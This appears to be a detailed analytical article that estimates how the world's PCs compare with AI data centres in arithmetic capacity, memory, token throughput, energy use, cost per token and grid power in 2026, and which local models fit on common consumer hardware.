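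A rough online estimate from about 2021, now mainly of historical interest, multiplied 12 million graphics cards a year by 20 teraFLOPS per card and by five years of sales to get 1.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's records for 2022 show sales of data-centre AI chips equivalent to only about 0.3 million H100s. The comparison is loose because those records leave out earlier chips and the online estimate included some data-centre cards. Still, it suggests that ordinary graphics cards had more arithmetic capacity than AI data centres as recently as 2022. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 70 times as much data-centre capacity as they did in 2022.

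### A worldwide estimate for autumn 2026

A better estimate would multiply the number of PCs in each class by that class's typical speed, then compare the total with data-centre capacity on the same date. The best figure for data centres at the end of September 2026 is about 40 million H100e sold.

Epoch AI's 2.6-fold growth figure supports that number. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI's sales list gives about 12.6 million H100e for the earlier date, which implies about 33 million for the later one. Another 8 million or so in the third quarter brings the total to 41 million.

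In July 2026 the New York Times put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That count may well be right, but a chip sold in 2026 has far more computing power than one H100. Using 20 million as the number of H100e for autumn 2026 would double the apparent contribution of PCs.

For PCs, the low case below sets every assumption to lower the estimate, and the high case sets every assumption to raise it, so each case is less likely than any one of its inputs.

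| Class of PC | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU with matrix units | 120 million × 100 TOPS | 150 million × 120 TOPS | 200 million × 180 TOPS |
| Mac with Apple's own chips | 100 million × 15 TOPS | 115 million × 25 TOPS | 130 million × 50 TOPS |
| Windows laptop with an NPU | 70 million × 15 TOPS | 110 million × 30 TOPS | 150 million × 45 TOPS |
| PC with no accelerator | 1 billion × 1 TOPS | 1.1 billion × 1 TOPS | 1.2 billion × 1 TOPS |
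| Total, million H100e | 7.9 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| Ratio to 40 million H100e | 20% | 32% | 64% |
| PC share | 16% | 24% | 39% |

Of the assumed speeds, the one for gaming cards matters most. The low case assumes that the average card is an RTX 3060, and the central case assumes an RTX 4060. The high case assumes 180 TOPS, because a minority of owners with very fast cards could raise the average well above the speed of the most common card.

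Treating every gaming card as high-end would make the estimate much too high. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how countries could check each other's use of AI chips, equates the computing power of 100 high-end gaming GPUs with that of 33 H100s. This ratio is correct for an RTX 4090 at 8-bit precision. Applied to all 150 million gaming cards, it would give a total of 50 million H100e, more than all the world's data centres combined. The central case gives a total of about 9 million.

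The next table shows how the central ratio of 32% responds to changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 120 million or 200 million gaming cards | 27% or 40% |
| Average gaming card at 100 or 180 TOPS | 28% or 43% |
| Average Mac at 15 or 50 TOPS | 30% or 36% |
| Low or high case for NPU laptops | 29% or 36% |
| Gaming cards compared with the H100 at 16 bits | 21% |
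| Only data-centre chips already running (31 or 25 million H100e) | 41% or 51% |
| Only PCs with a gaming card | 23% |

The numerical precision used in the comparison affects the estimated PC share as much as any of the machine counts. Comparing at 16 bits cuts the PC contribution by about a third. Delays in installing data-centre chips, by contrast, raise the PC share. Each chip's delay is temporary, but at this rate of growth many chips are always waiting to be installed.

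Some analysts would count almost none of this capacity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, counts only chips above a minimum performance. The threshold works out at 500 TOPS for 8-bit arithmetic, about a quarter of an H100, which excludes nearly every PC chip except the RTX 4090 and 5090. If 2% of gaming cards qualify, they provide about 1 million H100e and the ratio is under 3%. The threshold makes sense for a forecast about training large models, but it is less suitable for inference, since an RTX 4060 can run a small model well.

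The central ratio of 32% falls inside Dunnmon and colleagues' range of 30–40% only by coincidence, because their range is for the United States at the end of 2025. The worldwide inventory behind the 32% ratio, scaled back slightly to the end of 2025 and compared with 20 million H100e, gives a little over 50%. All these figures are for machines running at peak speed all day, which no PC does.

### Memory bandwidth and memory size

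PCs look considerably larger when the comparison uses memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Data centres had about 70 million terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth at the end of 2025. The chips sold since then have added bandwidth roughly in proportion to their arithmetic. A rack of 72 GB200 or GB300 chips has 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which is 8 TB/s per chip or 3.2 TB/s per H100e. Another 20 million H100e therefore added about 65 million TB/s, bringing the total to around 135 million in autumn 2026. If bandwidth had kept growing at its earlier rate of 4.1-fold a year, the total would be nearer 200 million, but the specifications of the newer chips make that unlikely.

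The central case for PCs uses the same machine counts and assumes a memory bandwidth of 330 GB/s for an average gaming card, 100 for a Mac, 110 for an NPU laptop and 40 for a basic machine. The total is about 117 million TB/s, nearly as much as data centres have. At the end of 2025, PCs probably had more than data centres.

Epoch AI estimates that 27,000 GB200 racks, with 13.4 TB of memory each, and 21,000 GB300 racks, with 20.7 TB each, were sold. Together they hold about 0.8 billion GB, and their chips made up roughly 40% of the world's arithmetic capacity at the end of 2025. If the remaining chips had as much memory relative to their arithmetic capacity, the total was about 2 billion GB at that time and 4 billion GB by autumn 2026.

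For PCs, only the memory that other programs leave free counts. The central case assumes 9 GB on a gaming card, 10 GB on a Mac, 12 GB on an NPU laptop and 4 GB on a basic machine, which comes to about 8 billion GB across all PCs. These figures are guesses, especially the one for basic machines, which depends on how many programs people leave open.

The table gives the ratio of PCs to data centres on each measure, with the low and high cases in brackets. Most figures are rounded to the nearest 5%.

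| Measure | Data centres, autumn 2026 | PCs with an accelerator | All PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 40 million H100e | 30% (20–60%) | 32% (20–64%) |
| Memory bandwidth | 135 million TB/s | 55% (35–95%) | 85% (60–140%) |
| Memory available to a model | 4 billion GB | 95% (55–155%) | 205% (105–335%) |

From the low cases to the high cases, the assumptions rise from 270 to 450 GB/s and from 8 to 10 GB for a gaming card, from 70 to 150 GB/s and from 6 to 14 GB for a Mac, from 90 to 135 GB/s and from 8 to 16 GB for an NPU laptop, and from 35 to 50 GB/s and from 2 to 6 GB for a basic machine.

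Much of the disagreement comes from the billion or so machines with no accelerator. They provide about 4% of the PCs' arithmetic, 38% of their bandwidth and more than half of their free memory. Every computer needs memory for everyday tasks such as web browsing, but only some need fast matrix arithmetic, so even old office desktops add to the PC totals for memory and bandwidth. Even a mid-range gaming card has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than an H100.

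Total memory is the measure on which PCs do best, but it is the wrong one to choose because memory is only useful for running a model if enough of it is in one place. Kimi K2.6, the large open-weight model that Epoch AI uses in its calculations, has about 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits. A single GB200 rack can hold more than 20 copies of it, while no ordinary PC can hold even one. The world's 8 billion GB of free PC memory therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to run that model on a single machine.

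The bandwidth ratio of 85% is also an unfair comparison, because data centres serve many users with each read of memory, which a PC with one user cannot do. The rack can read all 500 GB in just under a millisecond. Epoch AI calculates that, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, about 870 users can share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit.

Epoch AI has tried to combine these specifications in one measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent. According to iXBT's article, the standard request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, a GB300 counts as eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 delivered about half of its calculated performance, so the index overestimates the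 performance of at least some hardware.

Nobody has published the same index for PCs, but most would score close to zero. At 128,000 tokens, even the 17.2 GB cache of Llama 3 8B would not fit on a typical gaming card. But newer models store their caches more compactly, and short questions need little cache. The PC contribution therefore depends heavily on the kind of request, which a single percentage does not show.

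### How fast the ratio is falling

The ratio changes quickly because the two stocks grow at different rates. If PC capacity multiplies by p each year and data-centre capacity by d, a ratio that starts at r₀ becomes, after t years:

r(t) = r₀ × (p ÷ d)^t

With p at 1.25 and d at 2.6, the ratio halves about every 11 months. If American data centres grow at the world rate, Dunnmon and colleagues' lower figure of 30% for the United States at the end of 2025 would fall to 14% a year later and 7% after two years, even without correcting the speed of the PCs.

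A growth rate of 1.25 for PCs is generous. It would require owners, for example, to replace a sixth of the stock each year with machines two and a half times as fast. The RTX 4060 performs 8-bit arithmetic only about 20% faster than its predecessor, the RTX 3060. NPU laptops are improving faster, but they contribute much less compute. High memory prices also discourage upgrades. *The post-GeForce era*, an article on the future of PC gaming, reports that some memory kits have risen in price by more than 200%.

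The rate for data centres depends on spending and performance per dollar. ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* reports that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in its July 2026 quarter, up 117% in a year. The company expects total revenue to grow by 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, most of which falls in 2027, and Jensen Huang said that supply limits the figure while demand is "much greater". Epoch AI's latest estimate is that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If the 70% and 49% rates both hold, the capacity sold each year grows about 2.5-fold, or 2.2-fold with the 30% improvement that Epoch AI has used elsewhere. The 49% pace may not continue, because prices barely improved until mid-2024 and performance per dollar then roughly doubled with Blackwell.

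The table below starts from the central worldwide ratio of 32% in autumn 2026.

| Yearly growth of PCs | Yearly growth of data centres | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 2.6× | 15% | 7% |
| 1.25× | 2.25× | 18% | 10% |
| 1.1× | 2.6× | 14% | 6% |
| 1.25× | 3.3× | 12% | 5% |

The second row uses the rate that Dean forecast in April 2025, with the stock growing from 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026. Designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and appear to have reached 40 million roughly three months before the end of 2026, so that row may be too favourable to PCs. At the rates in the first row, even the high case for PCs falls from 64% to about 15% by autumn 2028.

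The fall would be steeper on the agentic measure, since Li found 4.6-fold growth in a year. iXBT reports that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 gave an eightfold gain per GPU, while moving to NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, should give a gain of about 2.2-fold.

### What would reverse the fall

The ratio will rise only if PC capacity grows faster than data-centre capacity, and that would not happen soon even if AI chip sales stopped growing. If sales stay at 8 million H100e a quarter from autumn 2026 onwards, the data-centre stock still grows from 40 million to 72 million H100e in the first year, then to 104 million in the second and 136 million in the third. Assuming that PC capacity keeps growing by 25% a year and that companies keep their old chips running, data-centre growth first drops below PC growth in the fourth year. By then the ratio has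 fallen to about 18%.

An actual fall in sales would raise the ratio faster. If sales halved each year, the data-centre stock would grow by 40% in the first year and 14% in the second, and the ratio would return to above 30% after two years. A slump would also free memory and manufacturing capacity for PCs. The most likely cause would be a loss of funding, or a shortage of sites and power that left customers unable to install what they bought. Weak demand looks less likely for now. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them about 3.4-fold. It describes the demand figures as highly uncertain.

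A surge in PC hardware could also reverse the fall, but just to keep the ratio at 32% while data centres grow 2.6-fold, PCs would need to add about 20 million H100e in a year. That is 0.08 H100e for each of the roughly 250 million new machines, so every PC sold, including the cheapest office laptop, would need an accelerator about as fast as an RTX 3070. That speed is four times the 40 TOPS that Microsoft requires for its Copilot+ label. The following year's machines would have to be about 2.6 times as fast as these.

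## What a PC delivers compared with a data centre

The world's PCs have about 32% as much theoretical arithmetic capacity as its AI data centres, but would probably produce only 2% to 4% as many tokens if each PC served only its owner. Most of this gap arises because data centres batch requests, so each reading of the model's weights produces tokens for dozens of users, compared with usually one on a PC.

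### The same model on two chips

A model with 14 billion parameters, all used for every token, needs 7 GB for its weights at 4 bits each. It loses some accuracy when compressed this way. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stanford group behind the 30–40% estimate, found that a 14-billion-parameter model answered 54.5% of a graduate-level test correctly at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits. But the 4-bit version did slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so most PC owners are better off with the larger, compressed model.

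NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, comes with up to 16 GB of memory and reads it at 448 GB per second. The card has to read all 7 GB of the model for each token, so it can write at most 448 ÷ 7 = 64 tokens a second for one user, which is several times faster than most people read.

The card's arithmetic units are almost idle while it does this. Each token takes 28 billion operations, and the card can perform about 47 trillion a second at 16 bits, the precision to which many programs expand the weights before multiplying. That is enough for 1,700 tokens a second, so generating 64 uses about 4% of the units' capacity at 16 bits, and about 1% at 8 bits.

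An H100 can read 3.35 TB from memory and perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. When serving one user, it generates at most 480 tokens a second, only seven and a half times as many as the gaming card, and it also leaves nearly all of its arithmetic capacity unused. In a data centre, however, an H100 rarely serves only one user at a time.

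Erdil gives the batch size at which arithmetic takes over from memory as the limit:

b* = (p × C) ÷ (2 × B)

As before, p is the bytes per parameter, C the operations per second and B the memory bandwidth. For this model, b* is about 74 requests on the H100 and 26 on the gaming card. Up to that number, each extra request adds almost no time, because the chip has to read the weights anyway. Beyond it, extra requests slow down all the others without raising total throughput.

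At b*, an H100 could in theory generate at most 35,000 tokens a second. If it achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic, it generates about 14,000. The 40% is a cautious assumption, because Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 test runs on NVIDIA GPUs and found that the GPUs achieved 65% of peak.

| | RTX 5060 Ti | H100 | H100 ÷ RTX 5060 Ti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations/s | 190 | 1,979 | 10 |
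| Tokens/s, one user on each | 64 | 480 | 7.5 |
| Tokens/s, one user on the card, a large batch on the H100 | 64 | 14,000 | 220 |
| The same, with 4,000-token conversations | 60 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Tokens/s, large batches on both, with 4,000-token conversations | 480 | 6,000 | 13 |

The third row shows the usual situation, in which a card with 10% of an H100's rated arithmetic speed produces less than 0.5% of the H100's output.

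### What the example leaves out

The 14,000 figure holds only for short texts, because it ignores the key-value cache. All users in a batch share the weights, but each has a separate cache, which the chip must also read for every token. If each conversation is 4,000 tokens long and its cache takes up half a gigabyte, as for Llama 3 8B, an H100 can hold about 146 conversations beside the weights. Reading its full 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds, so it produces about 6,000 tokens a second in total. The gaming card has only one small cache to read, so it drops only from 64 tokens a second to 60. Longer conversations therefore narrow the gap, as long as they still fit in the gaming card's memory.

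Reading a prompt depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth, and the H100 is about 21 times faster than the gaming card at 16 bits, even with a single user. At 65% of peak speed, the gaming card takes about seven seconds to read an 8,000-token prompt, and the H100 takes about a third of a second. Someone who pastes in a long document will notice this delay more than the writing speed.

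Mixture-of-experts models and speculative decoding both favour the PC. With a single user, a mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters for each token, so GPT-OSS-20B, with 3.6 billion active, could in theory generate about 250 tokens a second on the same card. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generation about three times as fast at a fixed batch size, but raises a data centre's total throughput only 1.6- to 2-fold because it doesn't speed up prompt processing. Speculative decoding helps only while memory bandwidth is the limit, which is nearly always the case on a PC with one user, so a PC should benefit more if it has room for the second model.

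At the average bandwidths used earlier, the world's 375 million PCs with an accelerator would together write roughly 10 billion tokens a second with this model, serving one user each. Data centres with 40 million H100e and full batches would write about 560 billion, or 240 billion with 4,000-token conversations. The PCs' output is about 2% of the data centres' in the first case and 4% in the second. The billion older machines add nothing for this model, because a typical one doesn't have 7 GB free.

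These percentages assume that every data-centre chip has a full queue of requests, which understates how much PCs deliver by comparison. They also assume that every PC is running at full capacity, which is a larger error in the PCs' favour, as the record of volunteer computing will show.

### When a PC can batch

A PC can batch whenever its owner has many requests that don't need an immediate answer, such as sorting a year of email overnight or summarising a folder of reports. It can also batch when several AI agents work on parts of a job in parallel, or when a program uses one model to generate 20 answers to a question and keeps the best. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest pooling requests from all the applications on a device, though they didn't test it.

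With 16 GB of memory, the RTX 5060 Ti can hold the weights and about 16 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. Serving them together, it reads 15 GB to produce one token for each conversation and writes about 480 tokens a second in total, eight times its single-user speed. The H100 is then only 13 times as fast, close to the tenfold difference in their rated arithmetic speed. So most of the PC's disadvantage comes from serving one user at a time rather than from its hardware.

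Memory also limits how many conversations a PC can process at once. Most gaming cards have 8 to 12 GB, so a 7 GB model leaves room for only a few conversations, or none. Owners of those cards could process more at once with a smaller model, but the answers would be worse.

### Measured throughput

Data-centre hardware has far better independent benchmarks than consumer hardware. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX that its *About InferenceX* describes as independent and vendor-neutral. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and hardware, plans to release a similar benchmark for computers "at your desk" in late 2026, according to its *Testing inference at all system scales*.

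The most useful figures for PCs come from users of llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models at home. They have reported about 83 tokens a second for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a Mac with Apple's M4 Max chip. That Mac's memory bandwidth would allow about 140, so it achieved nearly 60% of the theoretical limit. At the same efficiency, the 64 tokens a second in the worked example would fall to about 38.

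The table sets that result beside recent figures for data-centre hardware.

| Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Tokens/s per user | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Max Mac | Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | 1 | 83 | 83 |
| System with NVIDIA B300 GPUs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 216 | 216 |
| System with NVIDIA B200 GPUs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 | about 2,600 |
| GB200 rack, per GPU (estimate) | Kimi K2.6 | Hundreds per rack | At least 35 | about 5,600 |
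| AMD MI455X, per GPU | DeepSeek-R1 | As many as possible | Not a target | 21,333 |

The two DeepSeek V4 Pro results are InferenceX runs quoted in *InferenceX, explained*, a page by Morph, which sells AI services to developers. The runs used different chips, so the comparison isn't clean, but the pattern is what batching should produce. With 64 users, total throughput is twelve times higher, but each user gets a fifth of the speed and waits four seconds for the first token instead of a third of a second.

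The rack figure comes from Epoch AI. Its theoretical model gave more than 600,000 tokens a second for a rack of 72 GPUs, and calibrating it against InferenceX runs lowered this to 400,000. The calibration put memory-bandwidth efficiency at only 30%, worse than the Mac's, but that includes the time GPUs spend passing data to each other, which a PC running a model on one chip doesn't need to do.

The AMD result comes from AMD's own laboratory. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* notes that the test supplies all the requests at once and ignores how long any user waits. The result is an upper limit for work that can run overnight, and few chatbots will come close to it.

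Data centres can also devote hardware to generating text faster for each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report up to 500 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on a single B200 server with specialised software. No PC can approach that speed with a model of this size.

A very expensive PC can at least run such models. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) tested large open-weight models on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, a configuration Apple has since stopped selling. The models had to turn written descriptions into diagrams of cause and effect. The best local model, Kimi K2.5 compressed to about 3 bits per weight, took an average of 150 seconds per query, while three of the leading cloud models took 17 to 51 seconds.

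PCs compare much better when measured against the number of tokens people currently use. Based on Google's public statements, Epoch AI estimates that all of Google's services together generate about 130 million tokens a second, assuming eight tokens of prompt for every token of output. An RTX 5060 Ti running the 14-billion-parameter model would take about 23 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt and generate 1,000 tokens. About three million such cards running continuously could therefore generate as many tokens as Google does, and the world has perhaps 150 million gaming cards.

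That comparison counts tokens and ignores which model generated them. It still suggests that short, simple questions are a small load for existing hardware, whether in homes or in data centres. The capacity shortage that Epoch AI expects is mostly in long-context work by agents, where PCs are weakest.

### Capacity for agents

An agent, such as a program that fixes bugs, keeps long files and the results of earlier steps in its context, which sharply reduces throughput. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

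Operations per second don't capture a chip's memory or its links to other chips, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, included both in Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the index grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, which is so far below that range that uncertainty about chip sales can't explain the difference.

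NVIDIA's Blackwell chips explain most of the difference. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 provided another 14% of the agent capacity.

Newer racks do so well because their memory can hold more requests per chip, as a calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows. By Epoch AI's figures, the model's compact cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 9.2 GB for the 262,000 tokens in the index's standard request. The weights take 500 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, so the weights fill almost half of it and leave room for 68 requests, or 8.5 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20,700 GB, so the weights fill 2% of it and leave room for about 2,200 requests, or 30 per chip.

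Each GB300 can therefore hold about 3.6 times as many requests in memory as an H200, with only twice as much memory, because 72 chips share one copy of the weights. In the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. Higher bandwidth, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic presumably explain the rest of the difference.

None of this helps a PC, because it has no fast links to other machines. A single 9.2 GB cache would fill the average gaming card before any weights were loaded. According to SemiAnalysis, data centres move older parts of these caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and send each conversation to the machine that already holds its cache. A PC could also store older parts of a cache on its own drive, but only for its owner's conversations.

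NVIDIA reports an even larger gain from newer hardware, with a GB300 rack serving up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. The benchmark, from Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed (Artificial Analysis, *All articles*). But NVIDIA chose which result to report, and it applies to one model and one speed target. The benchmark's contexts average about 27,000 tokens, far shorter than those in Epoch AI's index.

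### Energy per answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on an M4 Max Mac and an NVIDIA B200, one query at a time, and divided each model's accuracy by the chip's average power. The B200 achieved at least 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt. Two of the study's 15 authors work at Together AI, which sells cloud inference.

Accuracy per watt is an odd measure, because it ignores how long the answer takes. A chip that uses half the power for ten times as long would score better while using five times the energy. In the same study's tests of agents, the Mac achieved 3.7 times more accuracy per watt on one set of terminal tasks than a server with eight H100s, because it drew about 300 W and the server drew 1,150 W. But the Mac took 22 seconds per query and the server took 2, so the Mac used almost three times as much energy per query.

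Accuracy per joule is the better measure because it accounts for time as well as power. The B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times the Mac's accuracy per joule in the single-query tests, and a specialised chip from SambaNova achieved about seven times the Mac's.

However, the power figures for the Mac look wrong. Dividing the reported accuracy by the accuracy per watt gives an average power draw of about 350 W for the M4 Max and 250 W for the B200. Apple rates the whole Mac Studio with that chip at a maximum of 145 W, which is also the lowest value in the study's range for its hardware. If the Mac drew 145 W, its accuracy per watt was about 1.7 times the B200's, and it used roughly the same energy per answer. The finding that local chips are less efficient on identical models is therefore doubtful, at least for single queries.

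Batching gives the B200 a large energy advantage over the Mac, whichever power figure is used for the Mac. In the study, raising the number of simultaneous queries on the B200 from 1 to 64 increased the chip's power from 255 W to 883 W but cut the energy per query for an 8-billion-parameter model from 6,449 joules to 548. The Mac used about 15,000 joules per query by the published figures, or about 6,000 at 145 W, which is 11 to 28 times as much as a busy B200. These figures cover only the accelerators. Including the server's other parts and its cooling would reduce the B200's advantage, but nowhere near enough to remove it.

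Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulate a system that sends easy queries to a Mac and hard ones to a data centre. They find large energy savings, which they attribute mainly to smaller models. A data centre could run the same small models in batches and save more energy.

Leitch's conclusion is more favourable to PCs, but it rests on a different comparison. Leitch works at Ruxton AI and proposes a local "AI appliance" as a product, and so has an interest in the result. Leitch estimates that a query uses 1.6 watt-hours on shared cloud services and 5.9 to 10.3 on the Mac Studio, which makes the cloud 3.7 to 6.4 times as efficient. The query times were measured, but the power figures come from published estimates.

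However, Macs can use less energy per query than servers that an organisation buys and leaves idle most of the time. An idle H100 server still draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, while an idle Mac draws about 25 watts. At 30% utilisation, Leitch calculates 19 watt-hours per query for the Mac and 37 for the server, and estimates that the server becomes more efficient at 85–90% utilisation. The paper's inputs actually give about 8 and 16 watt-hours, so the Mac still uses about half as much energy. But the server becomes more efficient only if the Mac stays at 30% utilisation while the server gets busier. When both are equally busy, the Mac uses less energy per query at every level of utilisation.

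The assumptions about the server are the weak point. The server has two H100s with 160 GB of memory in total, but the paper lists the compressed Kimi K2.5 at about 250 GB, so the model wouldn't fit. The assumed speed of one query every five seconds, or 160 tokens a second at 800 tokens per answer, is also very low for batched hardware.

A modern GB200 rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 160 with cooling. At Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 tokens a second, an 800-token answer takes about 0.09 watt-hours, some 65 times less than on the Mac Studio. Even if the rack were 90% idle and still drew full power, an answer would take 0.9 watt-hours.

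Leitch's crossover may still matter to a hospital or university choosing between a few Macs and its own server, but it matters much less to the world's total AI compute, because the companies that own most AI chips pool requests from millions of people.

### Cost per million tokens

Households also pay more for each unit of electricity. In the United States they paid about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, while industrial customers paid between 8 and 9 cents, according to the Energy Information Administration. Large data centres usually pay close to the industrial price.

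A PC with an RTX 5060 Ti draws about 250 W while running a model. At 64 tokens a second, it generates a million tokens in a little over four hours and uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours. The comparison below excludes reading prompts on the PC.

| Set-up | Electricity per million output tokens | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PC, 14-billion model, one user | 1.1 kWh | 18 cents, electricity only |
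| The same PC with 16 conversations at once | 0.15 kWh | 2.5 cents, electricity only |
| GB200 rack, Kimi K2.6 | 0.11 kWh | 1 cent, electricity only |
| Qwen3-14B from a cloud provider, August 2025 | Not published | 12 cents, full price |

The last figure comes from a price list that Saad-Falcon and colleagues took from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The price covers the provider's chips, buildings and staff as well as power, but is still lower than a PC owner's electricity bill for the same number of tokens from a model of the same size.

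Long prompts can reverse that result, because the provider also charged 6 cents per million input tokens. With eight prompt tokens for each output token, the customer pays 60 cents per million output tokens, while the PC's electricity costs 27 cents. Someone who mostly feeds long documents to a small model can therefore save money by running it at home. This assumes that the owner bought the card for games. If someone bought it only for AI at its launch price of $429 and used it two hours a day for four years, the card would add about 64 cents per million tokens.

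Data-centre costs are also falling quickly, partly through software. In its summary of InferenceX results, *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reports that a form of speculative decoding cut the cost of a million tokens on GB300 chips from about $2.35 to $0.11, at 150 tokens a second per user. PCs can use the same technique, and some programs for home use already do, but a PC can't spread the price of its hardware over as many users.

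### Power without a grid connection

None of this refutes Dunnmon and colleagues' argument that PCs can deliver AI computing where slow grid connections delay data centres. A slow, inefficient PC chip that has power does more computing than a faster data-centre chip sitting in a warehouse without it.

Household wiring can carry an extra 150 W per PC, which is a tenth of what a hairdryer uses, and no local transformer will fail because of it. Across the roughly 75 million American PCs with an accelerator, this adds up to about 11 gigawatts, or 1.5% of the highest hourly demand ever recorded on the US grid (about 760 gigawatts). PCs could do much of the work at night, when power stations have capacity to spare.

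But 11 gigawatts is a lot of electricity for the computing it supports. With realistic speeds for Macs and mid-range gaming cards, the 75 million PCs provide about 2 million H100e. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips provided more than 15 million H100e and needed over 10 gigawatts in total, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

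The figure of 150 W is too high for this mix of machines, most of which are Macs and thin laptops. If gaming PCs draw 250 W, Macs 40 W and other laptops 30 W, the total is about 7.5 gigawatts. PCs would still use more than five times as much power per H100e as a data centre.

The PCs compare worse when output is measured in tokens. Serving one user each, the 75 million PCs would generate about 1.8 billion tokens a second with the 14-billion-parameter model. About 4,500 GB200 racks could match that rate with Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, and would need roughly 0.7 gigawatts, including cooling. Running every accelerator-equipped PC in the country around the clock would therefore avoid the need to connect one large data-centre campus to the grid.

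Running the PCs would also cost households about $11 billion a year in electricity. The GPUs in those 4,500 racks cost about $12 billion at the prices Epoch AI uses, and they last for several years. In winter some of the PCs' waste heat would replace other heating, but in summer it would add to the air-conditioning bill.

If batching let every PC generate eight times as many tokens, as it does for the 16 GB card in the example, together they would do the work of nearly 6 gigawatts of data centres, which would be a serious contribution. But most of the PCs don't have enough memory for this, and it would also require a supply of work that can wait.

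Data centres can also shorten or avoid the wait for a grid connection. Some companies generate power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, and others could connect sooner by agreeing to cut their demand at peak hours. The grid argument is strongest for PCs that people are already using, which can answer a question with a few minutes of extra load instead of sending it to a crowded data centre. It is a weak reason to leave millions of machines running all night.

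## Which AI work PCs can take over

A PC's tokens are useful only if its model is good enough for the job. The models that fit on ordinary PCs at the end of 2026 can handle most everyday questions. They are much weaker at hard reasoning and at the long tasks that agents do, and those tasks take up a growing part of data-centre capacity. PCs could therefore take over a large share of queries without reducing the data centres' load by much.

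### Models that fit on common PCs

Epoch AI estimates the memory a model needs by adding the weights, the key-value cache and about 2 GB for the software that runs it. At 4 bits, the weights take about 0.54 bytes per parameter. By this method, an 8-billion-parameter model with 8,000 tokens of context needs a little over 7 GB, close to the limit of an 8 GB gaming card.

The table gives one example for each common amount of memory. Most of the model sizes come from Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*

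| Machine | Memory free for a model | A model that fits | Memory for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card with 8 GB | 7–8 GB | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 GB |
| Laptop with 16 GB | 8–10 GB | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 9.1 GB |
| Gaming card with 16 GB | about 15 GB | GPT-OSS-20B | 14 GB |
| RTX 5090 with 32 GB | about 30 GB | Qwen3.5 27B | 17–20 GB |
| Mac or mini-PC with 128 GB | about 100 GB | GPT-OSS-120B | about 60 GB |

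Phi-4 fits on the 16 GB laptop only if the owner closes most other programs. Google's Gemma 4 12B suits such machines better. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google designed the model for laptops with at least 16 GB and that its benchmark scores are close to those of Google's 26-billion-parameter model.

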